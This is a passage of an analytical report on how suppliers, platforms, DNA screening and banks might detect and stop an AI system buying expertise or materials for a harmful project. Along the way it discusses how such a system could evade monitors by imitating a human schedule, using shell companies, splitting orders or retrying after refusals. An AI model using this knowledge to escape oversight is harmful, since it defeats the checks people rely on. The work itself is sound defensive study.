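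A filter for software buyers would have caught the robot shell but missed the fraud. It would also flag more honest customers as more people let agents shop for them. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through connected accounts. Not everyone with an account lets the agent buy things, but suppliers can no longer assume that an order from software is unusual.

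Knowing that a buyer is software can still be useful. Know-your-agent checks would help the platform find the owner of an agent that may have exceeded its instructions. The platform could also limit how many jobs one agent posts in an hour, or require a person to approve the riskier ones, as Mehta and Deshkumar suggest. These measures help control agents without treating every agent as a suspect, but they do much less against misuse.

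### Pace and procurement records

The timing signs on RentAHuman look less promising in a broader study of how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped human control. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source investigation, then rated 12 kinds of trace by how feasible each is to detect and how much it would reveal. Four of the 12 are relevant to purchases.

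| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Work far more thorough than the task requires, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Reports in public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

Pace received a low rating because a capable system could easily imitate a human schedule. One interviewee added that an agent with plenty of time might not need to imitate one, because it could work through a large task in ordinary steps. Other interviewees saw more value in timing for now. They cited an agent that had been active on a code repository for 56 hours without a break, which no person could manage, but they expected such signs to become less reliable.

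These views are compatible with the RentAHuman results. The site invites agents to post jobs, so they have little reason to hide what they are, and their bursts of posts make them easy to spot. Bollinger and colleagues are more concerned with systems that have a reason to hide. A monitor could reasonably use timing to sort ordinary automated traffic, but the absence of bursts is weak evidence that a buyer is human.

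Suppliers also find it hard to see how fast a buyer is working. In the 13-day purchase, the specialist might exchange a few messages with the buyer and spend the rest of the time working or serving other customers. A supplier could notice very fast replies at four in the morning, but an honest company's purchasing software might send them too.

The procurement trace is promising in the different setting that Bollinger and colleagues consider, where an AI system authorised to make an institution's purchases gradually departs from what its managers want. Contracts might shift towards fewer suppliers, or repeated amendments might widen the system's own role. Outsiders can get some of these records through government procurement databases and freedom of information requests. In the study's hypothetical example, a defence ministry's logistics system drifts for six months, which would give an auditor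 time to see a trend. An unauthorised buyer with a new account leaves no such history, and a private company's orders are seldom public.

Interviewees had more confidence in signs of excessive effort. They said a human attacker tends to do the minimum, whereas an AI might rewrite a whole program when changing one function would do. Bollinger and colleagues checked this with only three of the experts, who were thinking of cyberattacks. Nobody has tested it on orders for skilled work, where an unusually thorough specification might come from a careful customer.

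One of the three also pointed out that human attackers often buy stolen passwords or tools, while a capable AI could carry out the whole attack alone and leave no trail in those markets. An AI system that has to buy expertise leaves a trail through its purchases.

Bollinger and colleagues present the ratings as working assessments because they had no confirmed case of a rogue AI to test them against. Their interviews on cybersecurity offer some support for narrow rules such as those for RentAHuman. Generic alarms for unusual behaviour have had mixed results, and manually maintained lists of known threat patterns have historically worked better. For specialist services, someone would first have to work out which patterns to list.

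### Suppliers that check the purpose

Some suppliers already review a customer's request before filling it. *Expert networks* sell conversations with specialists, often hour-long phone calls, mainly to investors and consultants. They are among the most direct places for an AI system to buy an afternoon of advice.

The networks tightened their compliance checks after American insider-trading prosecutions around 2010, some of which involved consultants who had sold company secrets through a network. A network typically asks for the topic in advance, checks whether it conflicts with the specialist's job and has the specialist agree not to disclose confidential information. Some clients' own compliance staff approve calls beforehand or listen in. A purchase can therefore involve several human contacts before the buyer learns anything, and the specialist on the call is another.

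These reviews are meant to protect confidential business information, not to identify dangerous projects. A reviewer who asks whether a chemist will reveal an employer's secrets may see no problem with a conversation based entirely on published chemistry. Networks could also ask what the client plans to do with the advice, but judging the answer would take technical knowledge. The specialist is probably the best person to judge it, and networks could tell specialists whom to contact if a question seems suspicious.

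Sellers of chemicals that people can use to make explosives have a clearer duty in the European Union. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 requires them to report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. The duty covers both attempted and completed purchases, and it also applies to online marketplaces. Grounds for suspicion include a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to prove who they are.

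The regulation addresses two of the weak points in reports from people, since it requires a seller who notices something to act and makes clear where to send the report. In the earlier example, 40% of the people involved noticed something odd, but each order had only a 10% chance of producing a useful report. If a similar duty applied to all five services and everyone complied, that chance would rise to 40%, and the chance of a timely stop with a 20-day response would rise from 27% to 78%.

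That is an upper limit, since some sellers will ignore the law or persuade themselves that an order is fine. The 24 hours start only when the seller becomes suspicious, so if staff take a week to read an order properly, the detection delay can reach eight days without anyone breaking the rule.

Such a duty would be hard to extend to skilled work in general. The EU rule covers a short list of chemicals, so a seller knows which sales to watch. A freelance engineer has no comparable list of dangerous questions, and a vague duty to report anything suspicious could produce many useless reports.

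### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have the most developed checks of this kind. Customers send a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the American think tank IFP, explains that an order identifies both the customer and the product. Software can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and customer checks cover details such as publications, institutional affiliation and sanctions lists.

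A DNA supplier can inspect exactly what it is about to make. Few skilled services come with such an exact description, and a request for "help with a fermentation problem" may reveal very little. Sequence screening is also cheap. Customer checks cost more because people do much of the work, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. On a typical order of $70 to $210, checking a new customer would then cost less than 2% of the price, down from 7% to 20%.

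An AI system that buys through an invented company might fail these checks because the company has no scientific record. A system working for a real laboratory would have that laboratory's record. A genuine record may also not belong to the buyer, as Larry Wayne Harris showed in 1995 when he used someone else's credentials. The sequence check is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on who the customer is.

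For years, screening was mostly voluntary. IFP reports that the results were poor, and that its authors once had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to their shared office with no questions asked. They work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects, so they have an interest in stronger screening.

The US government issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening systems verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These systems will send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. This could shorten the detection delay,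 since reporting will no longer depend on a supplier's decision to call. The previous framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that suppliers may screen everyone but don't have to. For now, an AI system that bought DNA with private money would face whatever checks the supplier had adopted. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes federal health guidance that recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of anyone who receives a sequence of concern and that all parties keep records, but the guidance carries no penalty for failing to do so.

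NTI wants Congress to close the gap by combining two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bipartisan proposal from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require audits, adversarial tests, and screening by all suppliers that sell to American customers.

Elsewhere, as of June 2026, the EU had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand had introduced legislation and the UK had made mandatory screening a priority. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, because they want access to the US market. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American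 research grants.

Partial coverage matters because a refused buyer can try again. Let *p* be the chance that a harmful order gets through at a randomly chosen supplier, and *s* the chance that a refusal leads to something that ends the effort, such as a visit from the police. If the buyer keeps trying until it succeeds or someone stops it, then

P(buyer succeeds) = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − s))

Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and that screening catches 90% of harmful ones. Each harmful order then has a 28% chance of getting through. If half of all refusals end the effort and the buyer tries again after the rest, it succeeds 44% of the time. If only 20% of suppliers screen, it succeeds 90% of the time. If refusals have no consequences, the buyer eventually succeeds however many suppliers screen. Refusing an order without reporting it therefore does little more than delay a patient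 buyer.

IFP used a more detailed model, which also allows for deterrence, and concluded that patchy screening achieves almost nothing. Protection improved rapidly once coverage passed 50–60%, and IFP set a target of more than 80% of suppliers by 2030. Its argument depends partly on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen. CITI Program reports that the US health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers. Grant holders need this list to comply, but it will reduce buyers' uncertainty about which suppliers screen.

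Instead of buying DNA, an AI system might pay someone to run the experiment. Rules for such services are at a much earlier stage than those for DNA. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) announced a new programme at Sentinel Bio that will focus first on some biological materials and on services such as automated laboratories and contract research organisations, which do laboratory work for clients. They are also looking for better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police, because they don't think refusals are enough on their own.

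### Comparing orders across sellers

Even a careful supplier knows only what its own customers ask for. If sellers pooled their data, a monitor could notice that a customer refused by one laboratory had gone to another, or that several harmless-looking orders made sense only as parts of the same project. It could also better estimate what the buyer still needed, and so how much time remained to intervene.

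A combination of orders can be much more unusual than any single order in it. Suppose 100,000 customers use a group of suppliers, and 1% of them order each of three services. Each supplier sees 1,000 customers for its service, but if the choices were independent, the expected number of customers who ordered all three would be only 0.1. In practice the choices are related, because honest projects often need the same set of services. A rare combination would therefore be a reason to ask questions, not proof of harm.

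The DNA industry has started to build tools for this. IFP describes early work on a clearinghouse that would detect related orders split among suppliers. It also proposes a shared credential that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once for every supplier and AI platform. This would save honest customers time, and because the same credential would appear on each order, it would also reveal suspicious patterns across sellers.

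The more sellers share, the more such a system can find, but the costs rise as well.

| What sellers share | What a monitor could find | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and flags | A refused customer who tries another seller | One mistaken flag can follow an honest customer everywhere |
| Customer names and types of service | Unusual combinations that no seller flagged | Competitors might learn which fields a company is entering |
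| Full orders | Orders whose purpose is clear only when combined | A leak could expose designs, unpublished research and trade secrets |

Sharing flags alone is the cheapest option, but it can't expose a project in which every order looked ordinary to the seller. Sharing full orders could in principle, but a drug company might reasonably refuse to let anyone else see two years of its laboratory requests, and academic researchers might worry that a rival would learn about their experiments before publication. A database of full orders would also attract thieves. Bollinger and colleagues warn that any organisation that collects signals about AI systems could become a target for spies, and perhaps for the systems it monitors.

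Technical safeguards can reduce some of these drawbacks. Sellers could compare coded versions of customer identifiers and reveal details only when a match deserves review. Google's payment protocol similarly uses a hash to match a payment to an order. This works better for identifiers than for descriptions of skilled work, since two people rarely describe the same job in the same words. It also fails if the buyer uses a different name with each supplier, which shell companies make possible. An independent body could hold the data, delete it after a fixed period and give customers a way to challenge a flag.

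Persuading sellers to take part may be harder than building the system. Bollinger and colleagues suggest copying the groups in which financial firms share signs of fraud without exposing proprietary data. They favour voluntary participation because they doubt that a legal requirement could pass at present. Yet some of their interviewees thought it very unlikely that a meaningful number of companies would share AI safety data unless regulators made them. The financial groups also took years to attract enough members to be useful.

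## What payment monitoring can flag

When a buyer pays several suppliers from one account, its bank can compare the payments without asking the suppliers, who may never agree to compare their orders with each other. Anti-money-laundering law also obliges the bank to look for suspicious activity. But the bank usually sees only the amount, date, payee and perhaps a short reference for each payment, so it would have to recognise a dangerous project from, for example, a few payments to two laboratories, an engineer and a freelance platform.

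### From a customer profile to a report

*Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter of a 2004 study by the 9/11 Commission's staff, describes how American banks monitor payments. The technology has improved since then, but the steps are much the same.

When a customer opens an account, the bank builds a *customer profile* of who owns the account, where the money will come from and what transactions to expect. A new consultancy might tell the bank that it expects fees from a few clients and will spend them on software and rent.

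Software then compares the customer's transactions with the profile. Some of it applies fixed rules, such as a limit on cash deposits, and some uses statistical models that score how unusual a transaction is. The commission's staff point out that a large cash deposit is normal for Walmart but odd for someone whose only declared income is a Social Security cheque. They add that banks can safely ignore many smaller transactions, because money laundering involves large sums. But a bank that ignores them could miss most payments for an afternoon of advice.

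A transaction that breaks a rule or scores highly produces an *alert*, which an analyst reviews. The analyst may look through the account's history or ask the customer for an explanation. If the alert came from the consultancy's first payment to a laboratory, the analyst may find that the consultancy has a new client and close the alert. Bank tellers can also raise a concern when a customer behaves strangely.

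If the bank is still suspicious after this review, it files a *suspicious activity report* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a bank survey in which each report took an average of 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate.

FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that police, tax investigators and security agencies can search. An investigator who already has a suspect can look up that person's name, but a report about someone no one is investigating may go unread for much longer.

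The bank has 30 days to file a report after it detects suspicious activity, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. In the earlier example of five purchases over 39 days, suppose the bank became suspicious of each order on the day the system placed it and filed 30 days later. A report on the first order would leave nine days to act, and a report on the second would leave six. Reports on the other three would arrive after the effort had ended. If the bank took the full 60 days, every report would be too late. A bank can file sooner, and it must phone the authorities about violations that need immediate attention, but an analyst who sees only a slightly odd payment has no reason to treat it as urgent.

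### How many alerts lead anywhere

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

The best-known figures on what happens before and after banks file suspicious activity reports come from a 2018 Bank Policy Institute study, *Getting to Effectiveness*. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering?* reports that 19 major banks filed 640,000 of these reports in 2017 from 16 million alerts. That is one report for every 25 alerts, so about 96% of alerts led to no report, or somewhat fewer if banks sometimes combined several alerts in one report. The American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* reports that, among the banks that kept track, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that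 share held for all 19 banks, investigators made one follow-up inquiry for every 625 alerts.

The institute has an interest in showing that the system is wasteful. In testimony to Congress, Court (2026) describes it as a research and advocacy group supported by banks with more than $100 billion in US assets. The institute's count of follow-up inquiries also leaves out investigators who find a report useful without contacting the bank. In the 2025 fiscal year, authorised users searched the database and related filings 63.9 million times.

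FinCEN's figures suggest that the reports help existing investigations more often than they start new ones. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, opened 11.7% of their 2025 cases because of a filing, usually a suspicious activity report. But the database held at least one filing about the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened. FinCEN has an interest in presenting the system favourably, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has called for a consistent way to track the results of efforts against illicit finance.

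Banks may also file more reports than they think useful. Baer (2017), speaking for the banking industry, told Congress that banks file "defensive" reports to protect themselves in case a customer turns out to be a criminal. He argued that regulators can easily count reports, but nobody measures how much they help. An unusual AI customer might well prompt a defensive report, but it would be one of millions.

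### Ten thousand false alarms

Banks have seen many cases of money laundering. Purchases for a dangerous AI project are probably far rarer, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. The *base rate* is the share of all transactions that a monitor is meant to flag. Nobody has measured it for these purchases, but suppose that one order in ten million belongs to a dangerous project.

Suppose also that a test catches 99% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary ones. Out of ten million orders, it will almost certainly flag the dangerous one, but it will also flag about 10,000 ordinary ones. If ten analysts each work 40 hours a week and spend half an hour on each alarm, they will need more than 12 weeks to check them all. On average, they would reach the dangerous order after about six weeks, when the 39-day effort would already be over.

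The general rule is

*odds after a flag = odds before it × (share of dangerous orders flagged / share of ordinary orders flagged)*

The fraction in brackets is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an order is dangerous by 990, but this raises them only from one in ten million to about one in 10,000. Catching the last 1% of dangerous orders would barely change these odds. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000.

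A second test helps much more. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will flag only 0.1% of the first test's 10,000 false alarms, which leaves ten. The table compares this strong test with a weaker one that catches half of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In both cases, the monitor acts only on orders that every test flags.

| Signals required | Strong tests: dangerous orders caught | Strong tests: false alarms per true one | Weak tests: dangerous orders caught | Weak tests: false alarms per true one |
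|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 10,000 | 50% | 200,000 |
| 2 | 98% | 10 | 25% | 4,000 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.01 | 13% | 80 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.00001 | 6% | 1.6 |

Requiring all four weak signals keeps the number of false alarms manageable but misses 94% of the dangerous orders. Requiring any three of the four would catch 31%, with about 127 false alarms for each true one. Banks make a similar compromise when their scoring models add up several mild signs instead of requiring all of them.

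The table assumes that errors are independent, but a bank's signals are often correlated. An honest new company may have a young account, foreign suppliers and a sudden rise in spending, all for the same reason. If 10% of the ordinary orders that fail the first strong test also fail the second, the two tests together leave 1,000 false alarms instead of ten.

A supplier's judgement is more likely to add new information, because it concerns what the customer ordered, as in Khalid Aldawsari's case. If one in 100 orders flagged by suppliers were really dangerous, the strong bank test would be very useful, even though it produced 10,000 false alarms on its own. A positive result would raise the odds to about ten to one in favour of danger.

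Section 314(b), a provision of US law, also lets registered financial institutions share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN counts more than 7,200 registered institutions, but only about 65,500 (1.4%) of the 4.8 million reports in 2025 mentioned such sharing. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that FinCEN clarified in June 2026 what banks may share to stop scams. The Bank Policy Institute welcomed the clarification but wants Congress to write the protection into law.

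### Looking across the whole network

Data from a payment system, which carries money between banks, can reveal patterns that no single bank can see. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from *Project Hertha*, a 2025 experiment by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

No suitable set of real payments existed, so the project simulated one. An AI model trained on anonymised bank data generated a year of activity, with 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. The researchers added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, designed with expert advice. About 1% of the accounts were illicit. Each bank had full data on its own customers, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts.

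The researchers trained detection models on seven of the ten types of scheme and held out the other three as unfamiliar patterns. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest.

| Who looked | Illicit accounts found | Familiar patterns | Unfamiliar patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 44% | 52% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 48% | 31% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 49% | 57% | 41% |

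The network view helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts overall and 26% more of those with unfamiliar patterns. These are relative gains, so the 26% gain is a rise from 33% to 41%. The gains were largest for schemes that spread money across many accounts at different banks, and smallest for those that used few accounts or relied partly on cash.

An AI system that pays five suppliers from one account looks more like the second kind. Its bank already sees every payment, so monitoring by the payment system adds little. Monitoring across banks could be more valuable if the AI system used several accounts at different banks.

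The unfamiliar schemes were still money laundering, and they shared warning signs with the schemes in the training data, such as abrupt changes in behaviour and unusually large deposits. A model trained on familiar schemes could therefore recognise 31% of the accounts in unfamiliar ones. A model given no past examples, which looked for anything unusual, found only 5% of those accounts. Between 92% and 95% of the flags from this kind of model were wrong.

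Even the best result depends on illicit accounts being fairly common. In the simulation, about half of the flags from banks and the payment system together were correct. If only one account in ten million were dangerous, the same model would raise more than 100,000 false alarms for each dangerous account it found. At a stricter setting, where the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of its flags were correct, but by a rough calculation it found only a fifth of the illicit accounts. At one dangerous account in ten million, that setting would still raise about 5,000 false alarms for each correct flag.

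The simulation also left out business accounts and covered only one country. Its results may not apply to purchases of expertise, which often involve companies or cross borders.

### The hijackers' bank accounts

The financing of the 11 September 2001 attacks resembles a purchase of expertise more closely than most money laundering does. The 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* estimates that about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American accounts. Flight training was one of their main expenses, and they bought it lawfully from schools that also taught ordinary students.

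The 9/11 hijackers opened the accounts in their own names. They made occasional large deposits followed by many small withdrawals and card payments, much as other foreign students did. Their largest transfer from abroad was $70,000, sent from Dubai in September 2000. The sender later said that the plot's leader had worried about the size, but that he himself had not, because computer companies in Dubai often moved such amounts.

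In June 2001, a SunTrust branch in Florida refused to cash a $2,180 cheque for one of the September 11 hijackers because his identity documents showed different addresses and his signature did not seem to match. The manager warned other branches to watch the account for possible fraud. SunTrust had no evidence of a crime and did not report him to the government.

No bank filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded, even with hindsight, that no bank should have filed one, because nothing in the transactions pointed to a plot. The FBI later listed features the hijackers shared, such as heavy spending on flight schools and wire transfers from the United Arab Emirates. The staff thought this list might catch an identical plot but not a different one. A group of large New York banks spent two years working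 with investigators on a general financial profile of terrorists and decided it could not be done.

More recent figures are consistent with this weakness. FinCEN reports that filings are linked to 47.6% of the FBI's active cases in its organised-crime drug programme but only 15.1% of active cases in its international terrorism programme. Some terrorism cases may involve very little money, so the lower figure doesn't show that banks miss most terrorists.

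The same accounts could have been very useful to someone who knew who owned them. By August 2001 the US government had reason to believe that two of the hijackers were al-Qaeda operatives in the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small banks in New Jersey, and one used his debit card on 27 August to buy plane tickets for himself and his brother. The commission's staff think that if the FBI had obtained these records fast enough, it could have used them to locate both men, and perhaps others through shared addresses.

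Investigators can now search more quickly under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets them ask thousands of financial institutions whether a suspect has an account. The institutions have two weeks to report a match, or sometimes two days in an emergency. In one terrorism case, investigators had found two accounts by ordinary means and found 19 more through this process. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses.

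If a laboratory order looked worrying, investigators could use payment records to find the AI buyer's other suppliers, but they would have to ask each supplier what it had sold.

### When the payer is an AI system

A bank looking for an AI system's purchases of expertise has even less evidence to work with than one looking for terrorists. An engineer's fee or a laboratory bill may be only a few thousand dollars, and the service is usually lawful. Banks also have no confirmed past cases to train a model on. They could still flag unusual activity, but that method found only 5% of the unfamiliar accounts in Project Hertha.

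Simulated cases might partly make up for the lack of real examples. The BIS Innovation Hub suggests that payment systems without such examples could generate training data from expert advice and published evidence. For AI projects, experts could write hypothetical sequences of purchases. A model trained on these would reflect what the experts expected, which may differ from what an AI system would actually buy.

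An AI system's source of money could be easier to detect than its spending. Anti-money-laundering rules are designed to find stolen or disguised funds, so a system that obtained money through fraud might trigger an alert before it had paid any specialist. These rules would not help if a person funded the purchases from legitimate savings, or if the system was spending its owner's money.

Payment monitoring is more promising when the owner knows nothing about the purchase. If a payment is unusual for a customer, the card company can ask them to confirm it, which might take minutes instead of weeks. This works only if the message reaches the owner and not just the agent that manages their inbox.

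New rules could change what banks know about small customers and small payments. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reports that FinCEN is preparing a rule on how banks must identify their clients' real owners. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that in November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal that would have required identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments, and on cryptocurrency. Payments to foreign freelancers are often small, so the withdrawn rule might have covered some of them. FinCEN has also proposed a wider overhaul of money-laundering supervision, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, describes a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

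Software that can make payments is becoming more common. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked public servers that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. The number with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The work was part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England to find early signs of how agents might affect the financial system.

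Payment tools increased about 34-fold, but the total number of public agent tools grew about 36-fold over a similar period, so payment tools seem to have grown roughly in line with the rest. A language model sorted the servers, and human checkers agreed with its payment labels 83% of the time.

The count shows which tools developers have published, but it is a poor guide to how much agents spend. It leaves out private tools, and an agent that controls a web browser can pay through an ordinary checkout page without a payment tool. Stein warns that the method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as needed. For now, this kind of tracking could help a regulator decide when to ask banks and payment companies for better data. It can't identify a particular purchase, and a bank can often recognise an agent's payment only if the agent presents a credential.

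### Why hardware is easier to follow

Rahman (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, is much more optimistic about financial monitoring. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman considers a developer that tries to avoid limits on AI training by spreading the work over many small sites, and calls financial and procurement intelligence very well suited to uncovering such an operation.

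Rahman's argument depends on the cost of hardware. The cheapest operation in the analysis that would exceed a proposed legal limit needs about $1.6 million of hardware. One on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, needs about $441 million, and the largest needs $3.8 billion. Rahman thinks authorities could easily detect purchases in the millions or billions by private buyers in market economies. Splitting up the purchases might not do much to hide them, because money-laundering investigators already know how to look for people who divide transactions to stay below a reporting limit.

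Five services at $5,000 each would cost $25,000, less than a sixtieth of the cost in Rahman's cheapest case. Many ordinary companies spend that much on outside help in a month. An investigator can also count AI chips, and splitting an order doesn't change the total, whereas payments for skilled services don't give a comparable count.

Rahman also assumes that an operation could run for up to two years and would have to fit out buildings and employ staff to maintain the equipment. That gives investigators many more chances to notice it than a few weeks of purchases would. Even for hardware, Rahman does not estimate how often financial monitoring would succeed. He combines it with other measures such as chip registries, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

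Some of the argument also applies to expertise. Authorities could audit a company's purchases of expertise once they had a reason to suspect the company, as Rahman proposes for hardware. Purchases of expensive services would also be easier to detect. If a new company with no customers paid a contract research organisation $2 million, the payment would be far outside the company's profile, and its bank would have good reason to ask where the money came from and what the research was for.

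## From a flag to an intervention

Private companies can often act on a flag within minutes, but only against their own part of the purchase. The police can pursue the whole effort but usually need longer.

| Who acts | Legal power | Usual speed | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspends an account | Its terms of service | Minutes | Jobs on other platforms |
| Supplier holds an order | Its right to choose customers, within the contract | Minutes | Orders from other suppliers |
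| Bank delays or freezes a payment | Account terms, payment law or a court order | Hours; UK delays can last four business days | Work the buyer has already paid for |
| Developer or cloud provider cuts off the model | Its terms of service | Minutes, once it finds the right account | Orders already placed, copies running elsewhere |
| Police search, seize goods or make arrests | Often a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies | Hours in an emergency, otherwise days or weeks | Software on machines they have not found |

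Apart from the UK limit, the speeds are rough estimates, and they count from the moment someone decides to act. Reaching that decision can take much longer, as in the 22 days before Khalid Aldawsari's arrest.

A supplier can usually turn down a new customer without explaining why. Once it has accepted an order, refusing to deliver could break the contract, so it helps if the terms let it pause the order while staff check the customer.

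Cutting off a hosted model stops more of the AI's activity than any other step a private company can take, because the AI can no longer plan, write emails or place orders. But a laboratory that has already received a sample will still finish the test and send the result. If a person was misusing the AI to place the order, they can read the result themselves or give it to another model.

### How often a freeze works

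The best figures on stopping payments come from fraud cases. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to criminals. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%.

The rate was 61% for transfers to American accounts, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Subtracting these transfers from the total leaves a rate of about 52% for money sent abroad. FinCEN, which passes such requests to other countries, reports a similar 50% for the 2025 fiscal year. Only about a quarter of the money reported to its programme that year went back to the victims.

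A foreign request takes more steps than a domestic one. For a domestic transfer, the FBI team checks the victim's complaint and contacts a named person at the receiving bank. The FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* describes how the team forwards a foreign case to FinCEN, an FBI office abroad and a field office at home. FinCEN then asks its counterpart in the other country to act, and that country's law determines what the counterpart can do.

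FinCEN (2026) says it is most likely to stop or recover a transfer that is reported to the police within 72 hours. The 58% is an average over the cases the team took on, which have to meet certain thresholds, so it is not the chance of recovering stolen money in general. The amount frozen was about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre that year.

It can also matter who makes the request. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a criminal impersonating their lawyers. The buyers told their own bank, and the real lawyers tried several times to contact the receiving bank but could not reach it. When the FBI team asked the receiving bank for a freeze, the team learned that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

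The FBI process starts with a victim who wants the money back. When an AI system pays a specialist, both sides intend the payment to go through, so nobody has a reason to complain unless the AI stole the money or spent its owner's money without permission. The 58% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a bank would stop an ordinary payment for expertise.

### Four days to ask questions

A British bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, it has been able to take up to 72 hours longer, for a total of four business days.

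The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how banks should use the power to delay payments. A bank needs an objective factual basis for its suspicion, and an unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions. The bank can use the delay to contact the payer or others, such as the police, but must not hold the payment longer than it needs to. The rule doesn't cover card payments that the seller initiates.

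The government wanted to protect customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. When someone buys expertise for a harmful project, the laboratory receiving the money is usually honest and the payer is the wrongdoer, and in that case the bank can't use this power. If an AI system spends its owner's money without permission, the owner is still the payer, and it is unclear whether the software would count as "someone other than the payer".

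British banks that suspect the money itself comes from crime can also ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed with the payment. They then hold the payment for up to seven working days, and for another 31 days if the agency refuses. This could delay a purchase that an AI system funded through fraud.

Delaying a payment can also delay the work. Companies told the Financial Conduct Authority that a seller who has not been paid may assume the customer has cancelled, and withhold the goods or services. But a short hold may not delay the work if the buyer already had to wait for it to start. In the 13-day sample analysis, the buyer paid on day 3.5 and the specialist was due to start on day 8.5. A four-day hold would end on day 7.5, ignoring weekends. If the specialist kept the slot open, the result would still arrive on time.

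### When the result has already arrived

A bank can take stolen money back from a thief by reversing the transfer, but reversing a payment for expertise doesn't take back the knowledge, because the buyer can keep a copy of a report and remember an explanation. If a bank recalled the specialist's fee after delivery, the buyer would still have the result and the specialist would be unpaid.

For expertise, the intervention therefore has to come before the supplier hands over the result, and this deadline can be quite different from the one for recovering the payment. In the sample analysis, FinCEN's 72-hour window after payment ends on day 6.5, but the result arrives on day 12.5. A warning on day 10 would probably be too late to recall the payment, although the specialist could still withhold the analysis. If the specialist invoices after the work, the bank can easily stop the payment, but the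 buyer already has the answer.

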